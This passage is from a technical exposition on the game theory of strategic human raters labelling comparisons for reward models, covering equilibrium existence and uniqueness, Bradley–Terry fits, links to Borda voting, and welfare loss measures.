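Infinitely many equilibria would be a nuisance if they led to different reward models. In this game they do not, by a short derivation that goes one step beyond the theorems of Wu and colleagues. Suppose two equilibria had different learned points, a and b. The reports halfway between them would also minimise φ. The second part of φ is linear, so at the halfway reports it takes the average of its two values. But the first part falls below its average, because

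‖(a + b)/2‖² = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2 − ‖a − b‖²/4.

So φ would be lower at the halfway reports than at its minimum, which is impossible unless a and b coincide.

An example from Wu and colleagues has infinitely many equilibria of this kind. Two raters with equal weights report points in a square centred on the origin, and their targets are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each reports the most extreme first coordinate on her own side. Both want the learned point's second coordinate to be 0, and they achieve this whenever their reported second coordinates cancel. The learned point is therefore the origin in every equilibrium.

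Randomising adds no new outcomes either. Li and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the players, is a mixture of pure equilibria, and ordinary mixed equilibria are a special case. With the derivation above, this implies that raters who randomise still end up at the same learned point.

#### How much of this applies to reward models

Li and colleagues show that if X is a box, with a separate range for each coordinate, the game splits into one independent game per coordinate. This happens when a developer fits the gaps of many pairs and no response appears in more than one pair. The median formula then applies to each pair separately.

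Most comparisons overlap, but the theorem still covers one version of the game in which they do. Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often. The pooled fit then depends on the labels only through each response's win total, averaged across raters. If each rater's loss is the squared distance between these averages and the win totals her honest labels would give, this is a Battling Influencers Game. It therefore has a pure equilibrium, and all its equilibria give the same averages, so the scores are also unique whenever the fit is finite.

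A rater is more likely to think about scores or the trained model's behavior, and neither is a linear function of the win totals. Wu and colleagues report a small simulation in which a Bradley–Terry fit behaved almost like a weighted average, but they have no proof that this holds in general.

### When payoffs are linear

Wu and colleagues also consider raters whose loss is −t_i·x̂. Such a rater wants to move the learned point as far as possible in the direction of t_i, rather than toward a target. The other raters' reports only add a constant to her loss, so her best report is the point of X furthest in that direction, whatever the others do. This report is weakly dominant, meaning that no other report ever does better, though some may do equally well.

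Policy raters on a single pair behave this way, as do the raters in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, where each rater's payoff is linear in their labels. That model always has a pure equilibrium, however many responses there are.

An equilibrium's existence is easier to establish here than with targets, but its outcome need not be unique. Suppose two raters report points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and the learner averages them. One rater cares only about the first coordinate and the other only about the second. Each reports 1 in the coordinate she cares about and can report anything in the other. The learned point can then have any coordinates between 0 and 1, and each rater's payoff depends on a report that the other rater has no reason to make one way or another. Raters who are exactly indifferent about some pairs have the same freedom, but they would lose it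 if they had even a slight preference on every pair.

### When raters have a limited number of labels

So far, reports could take any value in X. In practice, a rater who labels a pair 50 times can report only multiples of 0.02. With finitely many possible reports, the potential φ still has a minimum, so a pure equilibrium exists. But the convexity argument no longer applies, and a set of reports may be an equilibrium without minimising φ.

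The number of equilibria can then be very large. Wu and colleagues let two raters each pick k numbers from a list, and the learner averages all 2k picks. The list consists of 2k, 4k, 8k and so on, together with their negatives. One rater wants an average of −1/4 and the other wants 1/4. The average is always a whole number, so neither rater can do better than 0. If one rater picks any k positive numbers and the other picks their negatives, the average is 0 and neither has a reason to change. A list of 20 numbers with k = 5 has at least 252 of these equilibria, and a list of 40 with k = 10 has at least 184,756.

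Equilibria can also have different outcomes when raters can choose from only finitely many reports. In an example from Hossain and Shah, two raters with own shares of 0.4 and 0.5 may report only 0, 1 or their own share. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, with an average of 0.45, because any lie available to a rater would move the average further from that rater's own share. It is also an equilibrium for the first rater to report 0 and the second to report 1, with an average of 0.5. If the raters could report anything from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium outcome would be 0.5.

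This example depends on the large jumps between permitted reports. If n raters each give N labels on a single pair, and judge an average by its distance from their own share, then the equilibrium averages lie within 1/(nN) of one another. Changing one label moves the average by 1/(nN). A rater whose own share is below the average by more than half that amount would gain by switching a label from A to B, so in equilibrium she must already report 0. Likewise, a rater whose share is above the average by more than half that amount must report 1. If two equilibrium averages were more than 1/(nN) apart, every rater would be below the higher one or above the lower one by more than this margin. No rater would then report more in the equilibrium with the higher average, which is a contradiction. With three raters and 50 labels each, the equilibrium averages differ by less than 0.007.

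### When raters do not know one another's targets

Li and colleagues also consider raters who are unsure what the others want. Each rater has a probability distribution over the others' targets and minimises her expected squared distance. Her best strategy is to report the minimum if her target is below some threshold and the maximum if it is above a second, higher threshold. Between the two, her report rises with her target at slope 1/w_i, which is steeper for raters with less weight.

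If own shares are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of n raters has weight 1/n, this game has exactly one equilibrium. Its thresholds are (1 − 1/n)/2 and (1 + 1/n)/2. In a pool of 100, raters with own shares below 0.495 report 0 and those with own shares above 0.505 report 1.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, its outcome can differ from that of the game with known targets. With three raters, the ramp runs from 1/3 to 2/3, so Dana reports 0.5, Eve 0.8 and Fay 1. The average report is 0.77 and the reward gap is 1.19, well above both the honest gap of 0.77 and the gap of 0.41 that they would reach if they knew one another's targets. Dana sees no need to pull the gap down because she expects her colleagues to report 0.5 on average.

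### Raters who each care about their own comparison

In the games above, all the raters care about the same learned point. Hossain and Shah instead study regression, where each rater cares about a different part of the fit. Their motivating example is a retailer that predicts demand at each store partly from store managers' reports. Each manager cares about the prediction for her own store, but all the predictions come from the same model.

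Rater i has one data point, with public features v_i and a private value y_i between 0 and 1, and she may report any x_i between 0 and 1. The learner chooses weights θ to minimise

Σ |x_i − θ·v_i|^p + R(θ),

where p is greater than 1 and R is a convex penalty. Ordinary least squares is the case with p = 2 and no penalty. Each rater wants her own fitted value, θ·v_i, to be as close as possible to y_i, and the proof requires only that her preferences be single-peaked. Some raters may be honest.

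The first step is to show that a rater's best reply is unique. Hossain and Shah prove that if she raises her report while the others keep theirs fixed, her fitted value always rises. At most one report between 0 and 1 therefore makes her fitted value equal y_i. If there is such a report, it is her best reply. Otherwise her best reply is 0 or 1, whichever brings her fitted value closer to y_i. They also prove that her best reply changes continuously as the other raters change their reports.

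Existence then follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a nonempty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point, a point that the function maps to itself (Etessami, 2026, *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*). Here, the function replaces each strategic rater's report with her best reply to the others' current reports. At a fixed point, every report is already a best reply, so the reports form a pure equilibrium.

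For uniqueness, suppose that two equilibria give different fits, and consider a strategic rater whose fitted value is higher in the first than in the second. If she reports 0 in the first, her report can't be lower in the second. If she reports more than 0 in the first, her fitted value there can't be above her target, or she would lower her report. Her fitted value in the second is then below her target, so she must be reporting 1 there. In both cases, her report in the first equilibrium is no higher than in the second. Every strategic rater's report therefore either stays the same or moves in the opposite direction to her fitted value. A fit that minimises the loss can't behave like this, because on the whole it follows the data. Hossain and Shah express this property of the fit as an inequality and derive a contradiction.

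It is not enough that each rater can raise her own fitted value. Hossain and Shah give a counterexample with two raters and a linear rule that doesn't come from regression:

- first outcome = 0.8x_1 − x_2
- second outcome = −1.2x_1 + x_2

Both raters want an outcome of 0, and they get it if both report 0. If both report 1, each gets −0.2 and would like a higher outcome, but neither can report more than 1. So there are two equilibria with different outcomes, even though each rater's outcome rises with her own report. Hossain and Shah leave open which linear rules have a unique outcome. Their proof suggests a sufficient condition. For any two sets of reports that lead to different outcomes, the products of each rater's change in report and her change in outcome must have a positive sum. In the example, both reports rise by 1 and both outcomes fall by 0.2, so the sum is −0.4.

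### The same argument for Bradley–Terry labels

Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies this condition, so both theorems can be extended to it. This extension is a derivation that Hossain and Shah do not state.

Let rater i label one comparison, and let x_i be her soft label, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of wins for the first response. Let v_i be the difference between the two responses' features, so that the fitted reward gap on her comparison is g_i = θ·v_i. This includes the case in which every response has its own score. The regularised fit minimises

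L(θ) = Σ [log(1 + e^(g_i)) − x_i·g_i] + (λ/2)‖θ‖², with λ > 0.

The reports enter this loss only through the cross-term −x_i·g_i. Now take two different sets of reports, x and x′, which lead to different fits with gaps g and g′. Each fit has a lower loss on its own labels than the other fit has. Write down both of these inequalities and add them. Everything that doesn't involve the reports cancels, leaving

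Σ (x_i − x′_i)(g_i − g′_i) > 0.

If only one rater changes her report, the inequality implies that her fitted gap moves in the same direction. The fit also varies continuously with the labels, because the penalty makes the loss strongly convex. A target rater on her own comparison therefore has a unique, continuous best reply, and Brouwer's theorem gives a pure equilibrium. If two equilibria had different fits, the argument for regression would make every product in the sum zero or negative, contradicting the inequality. So all pure equilibria produce the same reward model. The proof still works if some raters are honest or raters supply different numbers of labels.

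In an example with three raters and three responses, one rater labels A against B and wants A ahead by 2. Another labels B against C and wants B ahead by 1, and the third labels C against A and wants C ahead by 1. They can't all get the gaps they want, because the three gaps must add up to zero. Honest labels, with a negligible penalty, put A ahead of B by 0.40, with C halfway between. In equilibrium, all three raters report 1. Each response then wins one comparison and loses one, so all the scores are equal. By the uniqueness result, every equilibrium of this game produces this same reward model.

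The reports themselves need not be unique, because when several raters label the same pair, the fit depends only on their total.

The proof doesn't cover large neural reward models because their loss is not convex in the weights, so a small change in the labels can move the best fit to a distant set of weights. Best replies may then be discontinuous, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. The proof also requires each rater to care about a single number, the gap on the comparison she labels. This excludes a rater who labels many pairs and cares about all the resulting gaps, as well as a policy rater with three or more responses.

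### Policy raters with three or more responses

The Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem, an exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, is a standard way to prove that a pure equilibrium exists for general payoffs. It applies when each player's set of possible reports is compact and convex, and her payoff is continuous in all the reports and quasi-concave in her own. Quasi-concavity means that as she moves her report along a straight line, her payoff never falls and then rises again.

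Policy raters can violate this condition once there are three responses. In the following example, derived from the Bradley–Terry and training formulas, the game has no pure equilibrium.

Let A and B be two helpful answers and C a refusal. Gail wants the trained model to avoid refusing and doesn't mind which answer it gives. Iris wants it to refuse. The developer asks the two of them to label only A against B, in equal numbers. Other raters supply the same number of labels for each of the remaining pairs, and those labels are evenly split. If s is the pooled share of wins for A over B, the fitted scores are a for A, −a for B and 0 for C, where a is zero at s = 1/2 and grows in size as s moves away from it. If the original model gives all three responses equally often, the trained model refuses with probability

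1 / (1 + e^(βa) + e^(−βa)).

This is highest when a is zero. With β = 3, the model refuses 33% of the time if A and B are level, but only 9% of the time if all the labels favour one of them. Gail therefore wants a lopsided share, whichever answer it favours. If Iris reports 0.5, Gail's payoff falls as her own report goes from 0 to 0.5 and rises from 0.5 to 1, so it isn't quasi-concave.

Iris wants the share to be exactly 1/2, and she can always get it by reporting 1 minus Gail's report. But Gail then gains by changing her report in any direction. One of them therefore always wants to change her report, so no pair of reports is an equilibrium for any positive β.

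Pure equilibria can also fail to exist in other games about training data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies agents who choose how much data to contribute to a shared model, and gives a three-agent example with no pure equilibrium.

#### What randomising restores

A mixed equilibrium exists under much weaker conditions. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that compact report sets and continuous payoffs are enough. Payoffs need not be quasi-concave, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities she assigns to her reports. The regularised fit is continuous in the labels, and the trained model's choice probabilities are continuous in the scores. Policy raters therefore always have a mixed equilibrium under a regularised fit with finite β, however many responses they compare.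 If each rater has a finite number of labels, Nash's theorem for finite games guarantees a mixed equilibrium without any continuity condition.

At equilibrium in Gail and Iris's game with β = 3, Gail tosses a fair coin and marks either A every time or B every time, while Iris reports 0.5. The model then refuses 24% of the time. The gap between A and B is 0.69 in a direction that depends on the coin, so the equilibrium doesn't determine a single reward model.

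People probably wouldn't label like this. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (2010) describes mixed strategies as rather unnatural in voting and looks for pure equilibria instead. They seem similarly unnatural in labelling. Gail has to keep the result of her coin toss secret, and Iris has to report exactly 0.5 even though nearby reports would serve her almost as well against Gail's coin toss.

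### When the outcome can jump

All these theorems, apart from Nash's, require small changes in the labels to have small effects. A model that always gives the top-scoring response breaks this condition whenever the top two responses change places. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, explains that such jumps rule out applying Glicksberg's theorem directly. They can also leave a game with no pure equilibrium even when payoffs are quasi-concave. Reny gives an example by Maurice Sion in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The first wins by choosing 0 when the second's number is at most 1/2, or by choosing 1 when it is above 1/2. Whoever is losing can always win by switching to another number, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium.

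Reny reviews conditions that restore existence despite the jumps. For example, an otherwise well-behaved game has an equilibrium if each player can protect almost all of her payoff against slight changes by the others, and if another player's payoff jumps up whenever one player's jumps down. Auctions and price competition often meet these conditions because one competitor's loss is another's gain. Labelling games often fail them, because a rater who already marks A every time can't do more to protect a narrow win for A, and because a switch to B harms all the raters at once if they all prefer A.

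How ties are broken can also affect whether an equilibrium exists. Leo Simon and William Zame proved that a broad class of these games has a mixed equilibrium if the tie-breaking rule is left open and may vary with the players' choices. A developer's fixed rule may not be one under which an equilibrium exists. The finite number of labels helps, since Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in finite games whether or not payoffs jump.

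A top-response model can also have too many equilibria. Suppose three raters all prefer A on a single pair, but all mark B every time. If one switches to A, A's pooled share rises only to 1/3 and the model still gives B. No rater gains by switching alone, so the reports are an equilibrium. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) describes the same difficulty in elections where the candidate with the most votes wins. Almost any set of votes is a pure equilibrium in these elections, and even a candidate whom every voter ranks last can win. On a single pair, one can dismiss the bad equilibrium because marking A is never worse for these raters and is sometimes better. With finite β, the bad equilibrium doesn't arise, since each label for A makes the model a little more likely to give A.

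#### When the fit is infinite

Sets of labels that give no finite scores cause a similar problem. For policy raters on a single pair, this is easy to fix by defining the outcome of unanimous labels for A as a model that always gives A. Payoffs remain continuous because the trained model approaches this behaviour as the share of wins for A approaches 1.

With three responses, there may be no such natural limit. Suppose raters compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B. If A wins 99.9% of its comparisons and B wins 99.99%, their scores exceed C's by 6.9 and 9.2, so B leads A by 2.3. Swapping the percentages puts A ahead by 2.3. As both shares approach 1, either response can end up far ahead of the other, depending on which share approaches 1 faster. No definition of the outcome at unanimous labels can make the payoffs continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem no longer applies. A penalty on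 large scores solves this problem, however small λ is, because both scores then stay finite and are equal when both responses win every comparison with C.

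## Equilibrium labels when there are three or more responses

On a single pair, a policy rater always marks the response she prefers, so the only distortion is exaggeration. With three responses, labelling A over B also changes how both compare with C, and the trained model chooses among all three at once. A rater who accounts for these effects may do best to mark the response she likes less. The condition for when this happens is derived from the fitting and training formulas and is not a published theorem.

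### What one more label is worth

Training on the fitted scores r(y) produces, as before, the policy

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z,

where π_ref is the original model, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β means harder training (many papers use β for the reciprocal). A policy rater with rewards r_i(y) has the payoff U_i = Σ π(y)·r_i(y).

Raising the score of y makes the model give y more often and every other response less often. Differentiating U_i with respect to r(y) gives

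g_i(y) = β · π(y) · (r_i(y) − U_i).

The rater gains from a higher score for any response she likes better than the model's average response, even if it is far from her favourite. She gains little if the model rarely gives that response.

She controls labels, however, not scores. Suppose she switches a small number ε of her labels on the pair y, z from z to y. The win total of y rises by ε, the win total of z falls by ε, and the scores must move until expected wins match observed wins again. How far they move depends on H, the curvature matrix of the pooled loss (the negative log-likelihood). For each pair, let

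h(y, z) = N(y, z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) · σ(r(z) − r(y)),

where N(y, z) is the number of comparisons. This is the rate at which y's expected wins over z rise as the reward gap widens. It is largest for pairs that raters compare often and that the fit considers close. The entry of H for two different responses is −h(y, z), and each diagonal entry is the sum of h(y, z) over y's opponents.

To first order, the scores change by H⁺ times the change in win totals. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist, because adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, and H⁺ picks the solution in which the score changes sum to zero. If the fit includes a penalty on large scores, (H + λI)⁻¹ takes the place of H⁺, where I is the identity matrix. The rater's payoff then changes by

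ε · (φ_i(y) − φ_i(z)), where φ_i = H⁺g_i.

φ_i(y) measures what an extra win for y is worth to rater i. At a best reply, she always labels y over z if φ_i(y) exceeds φ_i(z), since otherwise she could gain by switching a few more labels to y.

Because φ_i assigns each response a single number, a rater always has a best reply without cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A, even though the rules allow them. If no two of the numbers are equal, her best reply follows one strict ranking in every comparison. When raters compare all pairs equally often, her labels are therefore equivalent to a Borda ballot, though the ranking may not match her true preferences.

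The same steps work for any payoff that varies smoothly with the scores; only g_i changes. For a target rater, who minimises the squared distance between the fitted scores and her own, g_i(y) is proportional to her score for y minus the fitted score. If raters compare all pairs equally often and the fitted scores are close together, she picks the response for which this difference is larger.

### Compromising and burying

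Suppose a model can answer a medical question with a refusal (A), a cautious answer (B) or a full answer (C), and Jane's rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1. The original model gives each response equally often, β is 2, and raters compare every pair equally often. The trained model currently gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. The fitted scores of A and B are therefore equal, and C's is 0.75 lower. Jane's payoff is 0.37. Counting one comparison per pair, h is 0.25 for the pair A and B and 0.218 for the other two pairs, which gives these values.

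| Response | Policy | Jane's reward | g | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal | 0.45 | 0 | −0.333 | −0.47 |
| B, cautious answer | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.207 | 0.28 |
| C, full answer | 0.10 | 1 | 0.126 | 0.19 |

Jane's favourite is C, but she gains more from an extra win for B. C is 0.63 better than the model's average response and B is 0.23 better, but the model gives B four and a half times as often, so raising B's score by the same amount helps her more. She always marks B over C, B over A and C over A. The labels for B over A and C over A exaggerate her preferences, and the label for B over C contradicts them.

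Her choice depends on how much she likes B. With the same policy, and rewards of 0 for A and 1 for C, she would mark C over B if B were worth less than about 0.50 to her.

Kate faces the same policy, but her rewards are 1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. Her φ values are 0.53, −0.35 and −0.18, so she marks C over B even though she likes C least. She does this because B is the main rival to A, her favourite, and C is too far behind to be a serious one. Voting theorists call Jane's strategy compromising and Kate's burying. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* uses computer simulations to estimate how often voters could gain from such strategies under eight voting rules, and finds Borda count among the four most vulnerable to strategic voting.

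Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable compromises over polarising responses. Strategic labels can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Jane labels in favour of the compromise because it is the best realistic alternative to a refusal, while Kate labels against it because it could beat her favourite.

The choice of comparisons can also cause misordering, even when the model gives every response equally often. Suppose all scores are equal, the policy is uniform, and a rater's rewards are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. If raters compare all pairs equally often, she labels in her true order. But if they compare A with C ten times as often as they compare either one with B, her φ values become 0.34 for A, 0.59 for B and −0.93 for C, and she marks B over A. Because B is in so few comparisons, each win raises its score a lot. The model then gives B more often,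 and A and C less often by roughly equal amounts. She gains because B is worth 0.6 to her, while A and C are worth 0.5 on average.

The developer can still learn from an exaggerated label which of the two responses the rater prefers, though not how strongly, whereas a misordered label shows the wrong response as preferred.

### Three raters with cyclic rankings

Exaggeration sometimes has no effect on the reward model. For example, suppose three raters rank the responses A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Each values her favourite at 1, her middle response at 0.5 and her least favourite at 0. They label every pair equally often, and the original model produces each response equally often.

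Honest labels give all three responses equal scores, because each response is one rater's favourite, another's middle choice and the third's least favourite. If the raters instead always follow their true rankings, the labels form an even Condorcet cycle. Each response still wins half of its comparisons, so the scores stay equal. Training on equal scores leaves the original model unchanged.

These extreme labels satisfy the φ condition. When the scores are equal and all pairs are compared equally often, H⁺ multiplies every entry of g_i by the same number. Since the policy is also uniform, φ_i follows the rater's true order.

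Truthful labels are also an equilibrium for every value of β. The first rater's payoff is 0.5 + 0.5·(π(A) − π(C)). If each rater labels each pair once, the other two raters' truthful labels give A one win and C three. She can add at most two wins to A, so A can't finish with more wins than C. The model therefore never gives A more often than C, and her payoff can't exceed 0.5, which she already gets by labelling truthfully. The same argument applies to the other two raters.

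If the first rater's rewards are multiplied by ten, A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 5. Under honest labelling, A would now lead B by 0.29, and B would lead C by 0.29. In equilibrium, the scores stay equal because φ is also multiplied by ten, which leaves its order unchanged.

#### Why the φ condition is not sufficient

The condition covers only small changes to a rater's labels. Suppose each rater in the cycle values her middle response at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and β is 2. Labelling in true order still satisfies the condition, and it gives the first rater a payoff of 0.63. But if she marks B over A every time, the model gives B 65% of the time, A 10% and C 25%, and her payoff rises to 0.68. Switching only a few labels from A to B would lower her payoff slightly, but switching all of them raises it because the model gives B much more often and C, the response she dislikes, less often.

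The condition can hold at a rater's worst report. In the earlier game between Gail, who wants to avoid refusals, and Iris, who wants them, an even split between the two helpful answers gives Gail equal φ values for both. The condition then places no restriction on her report, so the even split satisfies it, although that split produces the most refusals. The condition can rule out sets of labels, but a set that satisfies it still needs checking against larger deviations.

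### Voting equilibria

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as one in which voters act on their preferences and on their beliefs about which pairs of candidates are in contention, and the election result justifies those beliefs. They prove that such equilibria always exist and show that plurality voting, approval voting and Borda count can have quite different equilibria.

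Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, set out the voter's calculation. She assumes that her ballot's chance of moving one candidate past another is proportional to the difference in points she gives them, and to the likelihood p(y, z) of a near-tie between those two for first place. An extra point for candidate y is then worth

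Σ p(y, z) · (u(y) − u(z)),

summed over the other candidates z, where u is her utility.

The labelling game has almost the same formula. Since U_i is the average of r_i(z) under the policy, g_i(y) can be written as

g_i(y) = Σ β·π(y)·π(z) · (r_i(y) − r_i(z)).

Here the product β·π(y)·π(z) corresponds to the near-tie probability, so two responses that the model gives often are like two leading candidates. If all pairs also have the same h, φ_i is proportional to g_i, and the rater ranks responses exactly as a strategic Borda voter with those near-tie probabilities would.

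Labelling only partly matches Myerson and Weber's theory. In their theory, a candidate with a lower expected score is far less likely to be in a near-tie for first place, whereas a policy rater still cares about a last-place response if the model sometimes gives it. Unequal values of h can also change the ranking, as in the example where few comparisons involve B. Beliefs matter less in labelling because the fitted scores determine π, so a rater who knows the scores doesn't have to guess which responses are in contention.

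A rule of thumb from Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, does carry over. A rational voter gives the most points to the serious contenders she likes and the fewest to those she dislikes, and she places candidates with no chance in the middle of her ballot, whatever she thinks of them. For labels, rearranging Hφ_i = g_i gives

φ_i(y) = the average of φ_i over y's opponents, weighted by h(y, z), plus g_i(y) / Σ h(y, z).

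If the model almost never gives y, the last term is close to zero. The φ value of y is then an average of its opponents' values, so y falls somewhere in the middle of her ranking. This is why Kate ranks C between A and B, even though she likes it least.

#### A Borda election with a known equilibrium

Forsythe and colleagues ran laboratory elections in which participants earned money according to who won. In each group of 14, four voters preferred Orange, four preferred Green and six preferred Blue. Orange and Green supporters earned $1.60 if their favourite won, $1.20 if the other of these two won and $0.30 if Blue won. Blue supporters earned $1.90 if Blue won and $0.60 otherwise.

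Under Borda count, each voter gave two points to one candidate and one point to another. If everyone voted sincerely and Blue's supporters split their single points evenly, Orange and Green would get 15 points each and Blue would get 12. But if Blue seemed unable to win, Orange's and Green's supporters would all give their single point to Blue to avoid helping their main rival, and Blue would win with 20. In the only voting equilibrium, all three candidates are in a close race, and just enough of Orange's and Green's supporters give their single point to Blue instead of their second choice to keep Blue in contention.

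In the 48 Borda elections held without opinion polls, the first, second and third candidates received 39%, 33% and 28% of the votes on average. Forsythe and colleagues take these close shares as support for the theory. The shares are weak evidence for burying, though, because sincere ballots would have produced 36%, 36% and 29%. Blue's four wins in these elections, each by one vote, are stronger evidence, because if everyone votes, Blue can win only with at least three points from voters who like it least.

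The φ condition shows how policy raters with the same preferences would label in a large pool with the same proportions of each type, where comparisons are equally frequent and the original model gives each response equally often. When β is below about 7, there is an equilibrium in which everyone labels in their true order of preference and Blue trails the other two by 0.29. Orange's supporters mark Green over Blue because the model still gives Blue often enough to worry them.

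With harder training, the model gives Blue less often, and some raters start to bury their second choice by marking Blue over it. At β = 20, 16% of Orange's and Green's supporters do this, and Blue's score trails by only 0.10. As β grows without limit, this share approaches a quarter and the three scores converge, as in the Borda equilibrium. The model still gives Blue only about 6% of the time, because a tiny reward gap has a large effect when β is large. Gentle training therefore gives these raters no reason to misorder the responses, although they still exaggerate.

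### Overstatement in large electorates

A developer could let raters express degrees of preference, for example with a slider from "much worse" to "much better". In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier (2014) ask whether strategic voters would use such options under voting rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it isn't a mixture of other permitted ballots and doesn't treat all candidates alike. They prove that two rules with the same extremal ballots, up to a change of scale, have equivalent equilibria in large elections. For instance, grading every candidate from 0 to 10 is strategically equivalent to approval voting, where voters only approve or disapprove of each candidate.

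The proof uses Myerson and Weber's model. In a large election, one ballot has almost no effect on the chance of a near-tie, so a voter's expected gain is linear in the points she gives. A moderate ballot therefore has the same expected gain as a mixture of extremal ballots that gives the same points on average. If the moderate ballot is a best reply, so is every extremal ballot in the mixture, and replacing the moderate ballot with the mixture leaves the expected totals unchanged.

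This reasoning applies directly to a model that always gives the top-scoring response, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often. The top-scoring response is then the Borda winner, and the extremal ballots are strict rankings. A rater who marks A over B 70% of the time submits a mixture of "always A" and "always B". Allowing such mixtures would not change which responses could win in equilibrium.

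With finite β, the model doesn't pick a single winner, so the theorem no longer applies, but a similar argument does. In a pool of n raters who label equally often, one rater can change the scores only by an amount of order 1/n. The first-order change in her payoff is also of order 1/n, while the terms the φ condition omits are of order 1/n². The condition is therefore nearly sufficient in a large pool. When φ clearly favours one response in a pair, she does best to mark that response every time. The problem with valuing a middle response at 0.9 disappears if each of the three cyclic rankings has enough supporters, since no rater can then raise B's score well above the others on her own.

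Núñez and Laslier also show that overstating is not always the best strategy in a small electorate. In their example, seven voters give each of three candidates 0, 1 or 2 points, and one voter randomises. Two others value their favourite at 6, their middle candidate at 1 and their least favourite at 0. If one of these two gives the middle candidate 2 points, that candidate wins for certain and the voter gets 1. Giving 0 points also yields an expected payoff of 1, because the least favourite then usually wins. Giving 1 point yields 1.11, because it creates a tie that leaves the favourite some chance. Iris's report of exactly 0.5 is a similar case in labelling, because with only two raters on the pair she can produce the even split she wants.

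*Overstating* (2010), an earlier version of the work, adds that finer grades do not significantly change the set of possible winners in small elections either. So even though raters in small pools may use the middle of a slider, a developer shouldn't expect the slider to recover what strategic raters conceal.

### What extreme labels still reveal about strength of preference

A developer could work out a rater's reward gap on every pair of responses from enough of her honest labels. If the rater labels strategically in a large pool, almost all her win rates are 0 or 1, so the developer can learn only a ranking from them.

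Her labels carry no information about the size of her rewards, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the order of φ_i unchanged. A rater who cares intensely about the outcome submits the same labels as one who barely cares, if their rewards are in the same proportions.

Jane's labels still carry some information about the relative strength of her preferences, because her ranking depends on it. If her value for A is set to zero, her label on B against C shows whether she values B at more or less than about half of C. An honest ranking without noise would not show this, since she would put C over B in either case. The pooled share of labels for B over C therefore depends partly on how many raters with Jane's true order value B above that threshold.

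*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) describes the same effect in elections with three candidates. A voter ranks her second choice last when it is in a close race with her favourite and she doesn't much like it. She ranks it first when her favourite has no chance, it is in a close race with her least favourite, and she likes it a lot. Strategic ballots therefore carry information about strength of preference that sincere Borda ballots leave out. Lehtinen's voters act on noisy signals of one another's true rankings and don't anticipate strategic voting by others, so the result doesn't describe an equilibrium. But the φ condition implies the same link between utility and ballot.

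The surviving information is hard to read from the labels. Under Jane's policy, a rater whose true rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C also ranks B over C over A, so the developer can't tell a supporter of B from someone who is settling for it. The threshold also changes with the policy. If the model gave all three responses equally often and their scores were equal, Jane would mark C over B, even though her opinion of each response hadn't changed.

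## How much welfare is lost, and when it is gained

Suppose five raters each choose A over B 55% of the time. If they label honestly, the fitted share is 0.55, which matches every rater. If they are policy raters, they always mark A, and the trained model always gives A. The fitted share is then 1, which is a much worse estimate of the raters' preferences because it is 0.45 too high for everyone. But the trained model is better for all five raters, because they all prefer A.

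The welfare loss from strategic labelling depends on how welfare is measured. Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the fitted share and each rater's own share. Mean reward is the average, across raters, of what the trained model's responses are worth to them. Squared error suits target raters, while mean reward suits policy raters and anyone judging the finished model.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the standard definition of the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could achieve. Hossain and Shah instead compare the worst equilibrium with ordinary least squares on honest reports. For squared error the two benchmarks are the same, because least squares finds the smallest possible squared error, and on a single pair its estimate is the average of the honest reports. For mean reward they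 can differ greatly, because pooling honest reports may itself pick the worse response.

### Squared error on a single pair

If the fitted share is x, the total squared error of n raters is

n·v + n·(x − μ)²,

where μ is the average of their own shares and v is the variance of those shares. Honest labels make the second term zero. For target raters, the price of anarchy relative to honest pooling is therefore

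1 + (x − μ)² / v,

where x is the equilibrium average. The ratio is high when strategic labels move the average a long way compared with how much the raters disagree.

Hossain and Shah prove that this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of raters. In a version of their example with ten raters, nine have an own share of 1 and the tenth has an own share of 0.9. The tenth rater reports 0, which brings the average to 0.9, and the others can't raise it because they already report 1. The total squared error is 0.09. Honest labels would give an average of 0.99 and a total squared error of 0.009, so the price of anarchy is 10. One strategic rater is enough, since the other nine would report 1 either way.

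The ratio is at most n for any pool of n raters, which improves on the upper bound of 2n that Hossain and Shah prove. The equilibrium average lies between the lowest and highest own shares, so the error is largest when the average equals one of them. Suppose the lowest own share is d below the honest average. That rater contributes d² to the honest error, and the others, whose differences from the average must offset hers, contribute at least d²/(n − 1). Moving the average down by d adds n·d², which is at most n − 1 times the honest error, so the total is at most n times the honest error. The same argument works for the highest own share.

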